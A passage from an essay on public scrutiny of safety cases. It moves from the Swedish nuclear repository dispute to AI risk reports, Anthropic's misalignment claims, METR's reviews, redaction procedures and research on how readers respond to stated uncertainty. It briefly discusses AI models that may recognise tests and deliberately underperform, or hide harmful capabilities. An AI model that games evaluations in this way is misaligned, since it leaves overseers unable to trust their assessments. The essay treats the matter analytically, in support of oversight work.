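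On the same day, the Radiation Safety Authority recommended approval. It thought that SKB had shown it could meet the safety requirements, and that SKB could deal with the remaining questions at later licensing stages. The court wanted better evidence before the government decided. Neither had proved how copper behaves, so they disagreed largely about how much uncertainty was acceptable at each stage. In the RISCOM model's terms, an argument among experts about truth had become a question of legitimacy, much as it had with the sceptical geologist.

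Non-specialists could form an opinion on whether SKB should answer the court's five points before or after receiving permission, even if they did not know where the hydrogen came from. They could also see from the split that the two bodies had not copied each other's conclusion.

SKB submitted further evidence in 2019, which the authority found sufficient but the critics did not. The critics also pressed SKB for results from an experiment at its underground laboratory near Oskarshamn, where heated copper had been in clay for about 20 years. SKB recovered samples in 2019 and published its findings in 2020. It attributed the corrosion mainly to oxygen trapped at the start of the experiment, but critics thought there was too much corrosion for that explanation. Publishing the measurements allowed other specialists to interpret them, though it did not settle the disagreement.

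The state paid for the court and appointed its members, but the parties chose most of the evidence. An environmental group can use such a hearing well only if it can pay people to read thousands of pages. Swedish groups received money for this from a fund financed by the nuclear industry. Signs of capture might include a regulator dismissing objections without examining them, or a government approving the project without answering the court's points. Siding with the developer is not enough to show capture, because the developer may be right.

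The government approved the repository on 27 January 2022. The environmental court granted a permit with detailed conditions in October 2024, and SKB began work at the surface in January 2025. SKB still needed the authority to approve an updated safety analysis before it could excavate the repository, and it expected to deposit the first fuel in the late 2030s. The public argument delayed the decision and forced SKB to produce more evidence. But it began with researchers who had their own laboratory and were willing to disagree for more than 30 years, and residents could not have raised the objection by reading SKB's safety case.

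## Publishing AI risk reports when parts stay confidential

Outsiders can seldom repeat an AI company's safety analysis because they don't have its unreleased models or training records. A full account of how the company tested for biological weapons risks might also help somebody make a weapon. AI developers therefore publish some of their analysis and withhold the rest, so readers have to judge a conclusion without seeing all the reasons for it.

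### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

Developers usually publish a system card (also called a "model card" or "model report") when they release a model. As *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) explains, it documents the developer's safety testing, including tests of whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or use biological weapons. A system card is useful for reporting results, but it may not explain why a score of, say, 60 per cent on a biology test means that the model is safe to release.

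A risk report argues for a conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses several of the company's models together, including unreleased ones, and sets out numbered claims. This brings it much closer to a safety case than a system card is. But a safety case also has to define "safe enough", whereas a risk report can conclude that a risk is "low" without explaining who decided that a low risk was acceptable. System cards usually leave out how test scores relate to the danger, while risk reports are more likely to leave out how the level of danger justifies the decision.

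### Scores without an explanation

In June 2025, AI Lab Watch, a website that follows AI companies' safety practices, criticised the system cards of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argued that the companies usually failed to explain why their results, which often looked strong, indicated safety. It also argued that they did too little to bring out what their models could do, and published too little for outsiders to tell how much this mattered.

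A related post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, gives two examples. OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would cross its threshold for high risk. It reported o3's results on four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did well on the first and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain how these scores led to its conclusion, or which scores would have changed it. Anthropic claimed to have shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. But on at least one test, the model seemed able to do much better than Anthropic's set-up had allowed.

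The criticism of OpenAI is fair. OpenAI may have had a good answer, for instance that troubleshooting questions on paper are easier than laboratory work, but readers cannot examine an answer it didn't publish. Confidentiality is a weak excuse here, because a company can keep its test questions secret and still say what score would have worried it.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, gives developers a checklist for reporting how they test models for chemical and biological risks. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories: the test's relevance to a real threat, how the developer built and scored it, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, how well the model did, how people or other baselines compare, and how the developer interprets the results. McCaslin and colleagues want third parties to be able to judge a test's quality, which many reports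 do not allow, and they provide examples of reporting they consider exemplary.

The standard's first version covers only benchmark tests for chemical and biological risks. A developer could also meet every criterion and still misinterpret its results, although readers would find the mistake more easily. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compares the standard with three reports from the spring of 2025. All three predate it, so any gaps reflect the industry's habits rather than breaches of a rule.

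*Audit Cards* (2025) applies the same idea to the evaluators. Most of the evaluation reports it examined omitted important facts about the evaluators, such as their backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model. Leaving out the level of access may matter most, because "We found no serious problems" is much weaker evidence after an afternoon with a public chatbot than after three weeks inside the company.

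### The argument in Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's risk reports supply much of the reasoning that the earlier system cards lacked. The August report runs to 186 pages and covers events up to 15 July 2026. It examines three threats: misaligned models, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The chapter on misalignment has the most explicit argument, which consists of eight claims. In plainer words, they are:

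1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour, but that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed, and that appears only in certain situations, is low.
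5. Safeguards are likely to limit catastrophic harm from misalignment that is known or appears only in certain situations.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to limit catastrophic harm from misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately engineered a misaligned model is low.

Even someone who knows nothing about training AI models can use this list to find a claim to question. The seventh claim is the same sort of judgement as deciding that a repository's list of features, events and processes is complete, and no test can settle it. If the seventh claim is false, the risk could be high even if the other seven are all true.

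The third claim shows how an argument can contain an unstated judgement. Four smaller claims support it. Anthropic considers this kind of misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models, and "somewhat unlikely" given its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour. It also considers it "somewhat unlikely" that the training of these particular models produced the misalignment, and "unlikely" given its tests of how they behave. Anthropic concludes that the misalignment is "very unlikely", which is stronger than any of the four supporting claims.

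That reasoning can be sound if the four kinds of evidence are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each alone would divide a reader's odds by three, lowering their estimate from 50 to 25 per cent. Four independent pieces would divide the odds by 81, lowering the estimate to about 1.2 per cent. But if the other three only repeat the first, the estimate stays at 25 per cent.

Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If a model behaved well only during tests, that would undermine the company's assessment of current models, and probably much of what it thinks it learned from earlier ones. A 2026 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues more generally that system cards and risk reports present alignment tests as more reliable than they are, because models probably notice the tests and could deliberately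 underperform. METR's risk assessment relied on similar tests, though it expressed more uncertainty about them. An outside reviewer who uses the developer's methods may miss the same things, so the two assessments may not be fully independent.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", but acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". This is a good way to report a judgement because readers learn that Anthropic was choosing between two defensible ratings.

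Other parts of the report are harder to assess. One of the two main models in the misalignment chapter is identified only as "Model 2". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, speculates that it might be specialised for internal work or too dangerous to release. Readers can't tell the full scope of the argument without knowing which system it is about. The chapter also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. This review might catch inconsistencies, but it can't replace an independent one, especially in a chapter about whether Anthropic's models can be trusted. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, had the power to request an outside review but, according to Mowshowitz, had not done so.

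### What METR saw and where it disagreed

METR reviewed parts of the report anyway, as it had with earlier ones. In its first such review, METR (2025) compared redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. It found the redactions justified on balance. Both the report and the review went through several revisions, and Anthropic said the work had helped speed up some changes in its practices.

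The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), dealt with the possibility of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. Anthropic revised its report between 11 February and 3 March, so METR published a review of each version, with an appendix on the differences. Readers could then see which criticisms METR had dropped and look for the changes that answered them.

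METR also reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that the public could not see, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate where its conclusions depended on such material. It again published both versions of its review, and expected Anthropic to amend the public report in roughly the ways the updated review anticipated.

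For the August report, METR wrote two reviews on very different terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions when Anthropic checked the text. This is reassuring about that review, but even an unused veto can influence reviewers, who may soften a criticism before the company reads it if they hope to be invited back.

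The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on 5 November. It drew on a private version of the report and extensive internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. Both can be true, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger. A reader who saw only the overall risk rating would have missed the disagreement between METR and Anthropic about the threshold.

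The disagreement may be about the evidence, the wording of the threshold or both. Anthropic had updated its threshold for the automation of AI research since the previous risk report, so a regulator would need to compare the old and new wording to tell whether the models or the standard had changed. Timing also matters because METR published its view 113 days after the date the report covered, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5.

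### When reviewers cannot publish their evidence

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that they saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set out in its safety policy.

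METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to a German translation, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* on uncutnews.ch, METR told readers they would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. METR listed in a table the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what was confidential.

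Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted part of the criticism. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply, in which he wrote, "We redacted a lot," and admitted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster too, adding to the risk that worried METR. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stood against its safety policy.

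His argument is convincing for details of training methods. It is less convincing as a reason to withhold every conclusion about bottlenecks, because governments need to know whether the acceleration will continue. METR might have been able to publish how confident it was that each kind of bottleneck would not appear, without publishing the data behind the estimate. Anthropic could reply that competitors would learn where to look even from this, and readers can't settle that dispute, though they can at least see that it exists.

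### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea. A voluntary White House accord that several AI companies signed that month also encouraged them to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants people who have seen the confidential material to give the public their evidence and conclusions. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no shares in the company they assess. This reasoning is close to Goldman's advice to novices.

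Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrowly defined investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed; evaluators may publicly challenge redactions |
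| Highest (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle level |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. The public most needs a reviewer for this chapter because so little of the evidence can safely be published. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

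News reports differ on how METR's arrangement treats customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. According to NDTV, these are off limits to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists them among the subjects that Anthropic may redact from METR's publications. The difference matters because METR can tell readers whether an omission is important only if it has seen the omitted material. Otherwise, readers have to rely on the developer's word.

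Independence is also a problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, whereas it has discussed trials with non-profit groups that would use their own money. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company. They are right, because a consultancy that writes a damaging report risks losing a valuable partnership as well as its fee.

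OpenAI was further behind. In October it said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks. It had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this account. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. An evaluator who has every document but cannot talk candidly with staff will struggle to find implicit judgements. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help.

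Giving more reviewers access creates a security risk, because secrets could leak through any of them. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. A developer can reasonably ask for strict security before it shares its files, but it should not use that as a reason to choose only reviewers who are already its business partners.

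### What the law lets the public see

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Companies may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. The act does not require an outside audit. For models they use internally, companies also send risk summaries to the state, but the public cannot read these.

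New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The public may learn very little from an audit if only a statement that it took place is published, so the rules on publishing findings and dissent matter as much as the duty to hire an auditor.

The European Union relies more on confidential reports to a regulator. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Under the accompanying voluntary code of practice, companies send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model. The public may see a summary if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, but companies can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The regulator can therefore examine judgements that the public may never see.

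OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both the Californian and the European rules. It covers the models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models used internally that might get around human oversight. Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, and promised that the company would support state legislation until Congress acts.

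California's rule comes closest to making redactions useful to readers because it requires a reason for them. But a reason such as "trade secret" explains only why a passage is missing. A resident or journalist also needs to know whether the conclusion would look different with the passage restored.

### A procedure for redactions

The developer should first mark each redaction where it occurs, with a number and an indication of its length. It should also mark any paragraph it rewrites to avoid a secret and any code name it gives a model, since readers are less likely to notice these changes than blacked-out text. Each number should refer to an entry in the register of judgements, which can name the claim that the missing material supports even if most of the entry is confidential.

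The report should then state what kind of information is missing. Four kinds would cover most cases: information that could help someone cause harm, security details, commercial secrets, and personal or legally protected data. The kind affects how sceptical a reader should be. A developer has little to gain commercially from hiding a recipe for a toxin, but the label "commercial secret" could cover an embarrassing test result as well as a training method. Commercial secrets also lose their value fairly quickly in this industry, so these redactions should have a date for the company to reconsider them.

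A reviewer with access to the full text then states what each redaction does to the argument. The developer should have no power to edit this statement, except to remove the secret itself. The possible answers are few enough for a non-specialist to use:

| Reviewer's statement | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| I have seen it, and the conclusion does not depend on it | The published argument can be judged as it stands |
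| I have seen it, and the conclusion needs it | The conclusion rests partly on the reviewer's word |
| I have seen it, and it weakens or reverses the conclusion | The published argument is misleading without a correction |
| I have not seen it | The conclusion may rest on the developer's word alone |

The reviewer should also make one statement about all the redactions together, because several minor omissions can matter in combination. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a trial assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a good example. It states that, apart from what the report expressly notes, no redacted information from any of the four companies was important to its conclusions. If the developer disagrees with the reviewer, both should publish their reasons.

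Suppose the invented company with 60 failed trials keeps its pilot study confidential because the study describes how users get round the model's refusals. In doing so, it removes the assumption that a persistent user makes ten attempts. The public sees 60 failures, an upper bound of 4.9 per cent for each attempt and a limit of 5 per cent. All of this is true, and it makes the model appear to pass. With the missing assumption included, the bound rises to 39 per cent over ten attempts, so the reviewer would have to choose the third answer in the table.

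The company could correct this without publishing the study. It only has to say that a persistent user tries more than once, because two attempts raise the bound to 9.5 per cent. Readers can then work out that the model fails without learning how users got round the refusals. The same method will often work when a judgement depends on a secret number. The developer withholds the number but says which side of the critical value it falls on, and the reviewer confirms that this is true.

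The nature of the dangerous task is harder to deal with. Readers can check the arithmetic without knowing what the task is, but they also need to know whether failing it shows that the model can't help with a real attack, and they can't learn that from the numbers. The reviewer could say whether the task was easier or harder than a real attack, and why, but readers would have to trust the reviewer's judgement. Because that judgement is so important, a regulator could show the task to a second reviewer who was chosen without the developer's involvement and hasn't seen the first reviewer's answer.

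## Testing whether readers can scrutinise the case

Even if a developer explains every redaction and publishes its reviewers' objections, readers may be no better able to question the safety case. The only way to find out is to test the documents on readers. It is easy to measure approval instead of this ability, as the US Department of Energy did after its tours of Yucca Mountain.

Disclosure can have four outcomes, and each needs its own measure:

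| Outcome | How to measure it | Example from the invented AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Readers understand the case | Ask them to explain a claim in their own words | A reader explains why 60 failures do not prove that success is impossible |
| Readers trust the case | Ask how far they believe the figures and the people behind them | A reader gives the company 5 out of 7 |
| Readers find the weak point | Ask what the conclusion most depends on | A reader names the assumption of ten attempts |
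| Readers change the case | Compare the versions before and after they comment | The company starts testing repeated attempts |

People can reach one of these outcomes without the others. A resident may trust a regulator without understanding its report, or understand every sentence but not notice that the report leaves out an important event. She may also find the weak point, only for the developer to ignore her. Higher trust is a success only if the case is sound, because readers who properly scrutinise a badly flawed case should trust it less.

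### Four criteria for usable information

The Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012) argues that disclosing data achieves very little by itself. The Society, Britain's academy of sciences, wanted data to be accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable so that readers could scrutinise it.

Data are accessible if people can readily find them. A register of assumptions on page 900 of an appendix is public but hardly accessible. According to the Royal Society (2014), G8 science ministers and national academies added "discoverable" to the list as a separate item at a meeting in 2013.

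Data are intelligible when the people who want to scrutinise them can understand them. Writing the case in layers helps, but the Society thinks writers should also talk to the public about what people most need to know.

To assess a claim, readers need to know whether it rests on evidence or speculation, whether its authors are competent, who paid for the work and what else might have influenced it. The Society accepts that probably only an expert can judge competence. Everyone else, including scientists from other fields, has to rely on peer review, much as Goldman's novice does.

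Finally, people should be able to reuse the data. A journalist might want to know how the AI company's upper bound of 39 per cent changes if a user makes 20 attempts instead of ten. A simple calculator on the company's website would show that it rises to about 63 per cent.

All this is expensive. *An intelligently open enterprise* (2012), by a member of the group that wrote the Society's report, estimates that preparing data properly for scrutiny and reuse costs between 1 and 10 per cent of research funding. It also warns that large-scale releases of information do not usually meet the criteria. Meeting them for non-specialists takes far more effort than for colleagues.

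The Society had research data in mind, and its criteria do not fully cover judgements. The AI company could publish perfect records of all 60 trials without mentioning that somebody chose to assume ten attempts.

One of the Society's examples shows how much scrutiny good disclosure can attract. In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos seemed to have travelled faster than light between CERN, near Geneva, and a laboratory in Italy. They published their results in unusual detail, and more than 200 papers tried to explain or refute them. Many of these examined how the team had timed the particles. In February 2012, the team announced two possible timing faults, one of them in a fibre-optic cable, and later measurements confirmed that the neutrinos had not exceeded the speed of light. The Society does not say whether the outside papers led the team to the cable.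 The readers were also physicists, and few safety cases will attract so many expert readers.

### A test with two questions

Asking a reader two questions can show whether the judgements in a safety case are visible: which assumption does the conclusion most depend on, and what would overturn that assumption?

A reader who sees only SKB's drilling dose cannot answer either question. If the summary also states the assumption about the silver, they can name it and say that evidence of how much silver a drill actually brings up would change the figure. They don't have to know whether the assumption is true, which usually takes an expert to judge, but they now know what to ask one.

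Barrett and colleagues recommend using focus groups, usability studies or randomised trials with different groups of readers to test how well readers understand a safety case. They want the material's designers to stay out of the feedback rounds. Their advice mainly concerns diagrams for executives, but it suits public documents equally well. The organisers should recruit readers who did not help draft the case, give each of them one version and ask open questions, because multiple-choice options would reveal the answer.

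The organisers can mark the answers against the ranking in the register of judgements. But they should not automatically reject an assumption missing from the register, because the reader may have found an implicit judgement that the analysts overlooked. An independent specialist should look at every unexpected answer.

A test with 40 readers is large enough to expose a serious failure, such as only five of them naming the right assumption. It is too imprecise to choose between two similar drafts. If 28 of the 40 name the right assumption, the success rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 55 to 82 per cent.

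A reader could pass by repeating a sentence that says "our conclusion depends mainly on this assumption". That is still useful, but it shows understanding more than scrutiny. A harder test would use two versions of the case, one sound and one with a deliberate flaw, and give each reader one of them at random. The value of an objection then depends on a ratio like the one Goldman used for agreement among experts:

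P(reader objects | case is flawed) / P(reader objects | case is sound).

Suppose 60 per cent of readers object to the flawed version and 20 per cent to the sound one. The ratio is 3, so an objection triples the odds that the case is flawed. If 60 per cent object to both, the ratio is 1 and an objection is not evidence of a flaw. Those readers are suspicious of the case without scrutinising it. The organisers would have to tell participants about the planted flaw afterwards.

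No participant in the experiments described below was given a safety case and asked to find its weakest assumption. The experiments measured understanding or trust, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether readers can scrutinise a safety case.

### What readers make of "very unlikely"

Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested how people understand the probability words used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines "very likely", for example, as a chance of more than 90 per cent. About 11,000 people, across 24 countries and 17 languages, read sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probabilities the authors intended.

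Readers' estimates were closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended. When the researchers put a numerical range beside each word, the estimates moved towards the official definitions and readers distinguished more clearly between the words. The pattern was similar across the countries. This is good evidence about understanding, but readers who know what "very unlikely" means cannot judge from that alone whether a claim deserves the label.

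Anthropic's August risk report bases one of its main claims on judgements such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". Readers will probably attach different numbers to these words unless each has a numerical range beside it. A range won't remove every misunderstanding, because people's existing beliefs can also influence how they read numbers, but it gives readers a specific estimate to dispute.

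### Stated uncertainty and trust

Developers may worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known test of this worry. It reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and a fifth on the BBC News website.

In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a single figure, another saw the figure with a range, and a third saw the figure with a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number on a seven-point scale was 4.52 for the single figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Only the vague sentence lowered trust by a statistically significant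 amount.

Across all four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a vague statement lowered it by 0.55. A range hardly changed trust in the people who produced the number, while a vague statement lowered it by 0.21 standard deviations. The pattern was much the same for migration statistics, a more contested subject, whether or not participants viewed immigration favourably.

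In the BBC experiment, 1,531 readers answered questions about a real news story on the unemployment rate. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the rate of 3.9 per cent made the figure seem less certain but did not significantly affect trust in it, the statisticians or the journalist. These readers had chosen to take part and already thought highly of the statisticians, so they may not resemble people who distrust a nuclear company.

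Three years later, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people in 12 countries (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Participants read that about 17 per cent of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 per cent lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven, and adding a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. The range had no significant effect on trust in the source. In a second experiment, with 2,309 people in the United Kingdom, giving ranges for current or predicted deaths did not significantly lower trust.

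This replication strengthens the case for publishing ranges, but the same experiments suggest that many readers take little notice of the numbers in a range. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range around the unemployment figure, people's sense of how uncertain the figure was did not change significantly. In the British COVID-19 experiment, one group read a forecast of about 591 deaths a day and another read the same forecast with a range from 371 to 1,081. Both groups considered the number about equally uncertain.

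A developer could therefore publish a very wide range and keep the public's trust without learning whether anyone had understood how weak the estimate was. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that people may have lacked the context to tell a wide range from a narrow one. A developer can supply that context in a safety case by stating what decision would follow at each end of the range.

Averages also hide disagreement among readers. A review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes earlier studies in which government agencies gave ranges for environmental health risks. Between 25 and 49 per cent of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In small focus groups on breast screening, a confidence interval confused less-educated women and lowered their trust in the information,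 while more-educated women accepted it more readily. A developer that tests its documents only on well-educated volunteers could miss this problem.

### Balanced and persuasive texts

Stating a range is only one part of an honest account. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) tested a set of recommendations. They rewrote official texts written to persuade so that they would inform the reader, give both benefits and risks, disclose uncertainties, describe the quality of the evidence and correct likely misunderstandings in advance.

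In the first experiment, 1,959 unvaccinated adults in the United Kingdom read either the persuasive or the balanced text about COVID-19 vaccines. The two groups found their texts about equally trustworthy. In the second, 1,034 people read about building a new nuclear power plant. The balanced text scored 4.92 out of seven for trustworthiness and the persuasive one 4.70, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. In both experiments, people who started with doubts about the subject found the balanced text more trustworthy than the persuasive one.

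The nuclear experiment came a little closer to measuring scrutiny, because the researchers also asked participants whether the text was one-sided and whether it disclosed uncertainties. Participants noticed the difference between the two versions, but recognising that a text admits some uncertainty is much easier than identifying the uncertainty that matters most. The researchers also changed several things at once, so they could not tell which had affected trust.

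People who read the persuasive nuclear text expressed more support for the plant than those who read the balanced one, even though they trusted the text less. Kerr and colleagues could not tell whether the persuasive version had raised support or the balanced one had lowered it, because they had not asked about support beforehand. Either way, a developer that needs public approval has an incentive to write persuasively. A regulator that wants balanced safety cases probably has to require them.

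### Scientists who state their values

Many judgements in a safety case, such as how much weight to give caution or cost, reflect values. Elliott and Resnik (2014) argue in *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values* that keeping value judgements out of research that bears on policy is unrealistic. If so, experts could at least state their values.

*Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017) reports two online experiments on how Americans react when a scientist states their values. The 494 participants in the first experiment and 482 in the second saw a slide from a talk by a fictional scientist, Dr Riley Spence, about bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. In some versions, Spence said that he prioritised economic growth, in others that he prioritised public health, and in the rest he did not mention values. In the first experiment, he concluded either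 that the chemical was harmful or that it was not. In the second, he instead recommended either stronger or weaker regulation.

Stating a value never significantly increased trust, even among participants who shared it. In the first experiment, trust fell by 0.89 points on a seven-point scale when Spence favoured growth and by 0.46 when he favoured public health. In the second, it fell by 1.05 points when he favoured growth, and the smaller fall for public health was not statistically significant. Elliott and colleagues call their results exploratory. The participants came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and were younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general.

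Some of this trust may have been lost because readers were scrutinising the scientist's claims. Trust fell most among people who favoured public health when a scientist who favoured growth declared the chemical harmless. They had learned of a possible bias and allowed for it. Spence often kept his credibility when his conclusion went against his stated values. A developer that counts any loss of trust as a failure would be discouraged from disclosing information that reveals a possible bias.

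But the conclusion affected trust more than the values did. In the first experiment, participants trusted Spence 1.33 points more if he found the chemical harmful. They had very little evidence for judging whether he was right, so they seem to have based their trust partly on his result. A safety case reports that a system is safe, so readers may distrust its authors even when the work is done well.

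### Do diagrams help?

Argument diagrams are supposed to make reasoning easier to follow. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) asked people who work with the diagrams about this in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* They invited 45 practitioners and researchers and interviewed the nine who accepted, who worked in fields including cars, railways, medical devices and aviation.

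Four of the nine said the diagrams were easy to understand, and one assessor added that this was true "from a high level". In a later survey, the participants rated navigating a large safety case as the most serious challenge. Five recommended combining diagrams with text and tables. One analyst drew only small pieces of the argument and explained in the surrounding text why each was there.

This is weak evidence for giving non-specialists a small diagram with an explanation, because nine professionals gave their opinions and nobody tested what they had understood. A proper comparison would show newcomers the same argument as a diagram, as text or as both, with one hazard missing, and count how many noticed the omission. It should also record how long they took, since a resident may spend only ten minutes on the document.

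### Two objections to openness

Two philosophers have argued that outsiders' ability to question experts, assumed so far to be good, can do harm.

C. Thi Nguyen (2022) points out that experts often have good reasons that only other experts can appreciate. If they must justify everything to the public, they may invent simpler reasons. They may also start choosing only what they can easily defend, even when they judge from their training that something else would be better. Nguyen builds on the work of Onora O'Neill, a member of the group behind the Royal Society's criteria, who warned that demands for transparency can encourage deception. He thinks transparency does real harm, but he does not reject it, because it also exposes bias and corruption.

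Trying to make a safety case easier to explain could weaken the assessment behind it. An AI company might replace an experienced tester's open-ended investigation with a multiple-choice benchmark because a score is easier to explain. The German students in the TRANSENS workshops wanted indicators that were measurable and easy to explain, and a repository developer that followed their wishes too closely might neglect a better indicator.

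Much of the objection disappears if the developer has to disclose its judgements but does not have to convince everybody of each one. An engineer can write in the register that she rejected a weld because, in her experience, similar-looking welds tend to fail. A non-specialist learns that the decision rests on one person's experience, and another welding expert can assess her judgement. But an expert who knows that strangers will read the entry may still choose the safer-sounding option, so reviewers should ask experts privately whether the need to explain a choice influenced it.

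Stephen John (2018) argues that openness can leave people worse informed about whom to believe, because many people have a false picture of how science works. They imagine that good scientists are detached, agree with one another and follow fixed rules, so when they see ordinary scientific practice, they may mistakenly conclude that something has gone wrong. John's main example is the publication in 2009 of private emails between climate scientists, which damaged public trust even though, in his view, that trust was deserved.

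Annika Bratt of the Swedish regulator had a similar worry about the long list of uncertainties in SKB's safety case. The experiments on numerical ranges don't resolve John's worry, because the people in them saw a tidy statistic with a margin of error, which is very different from an argument between colleagues about which data to leave out.

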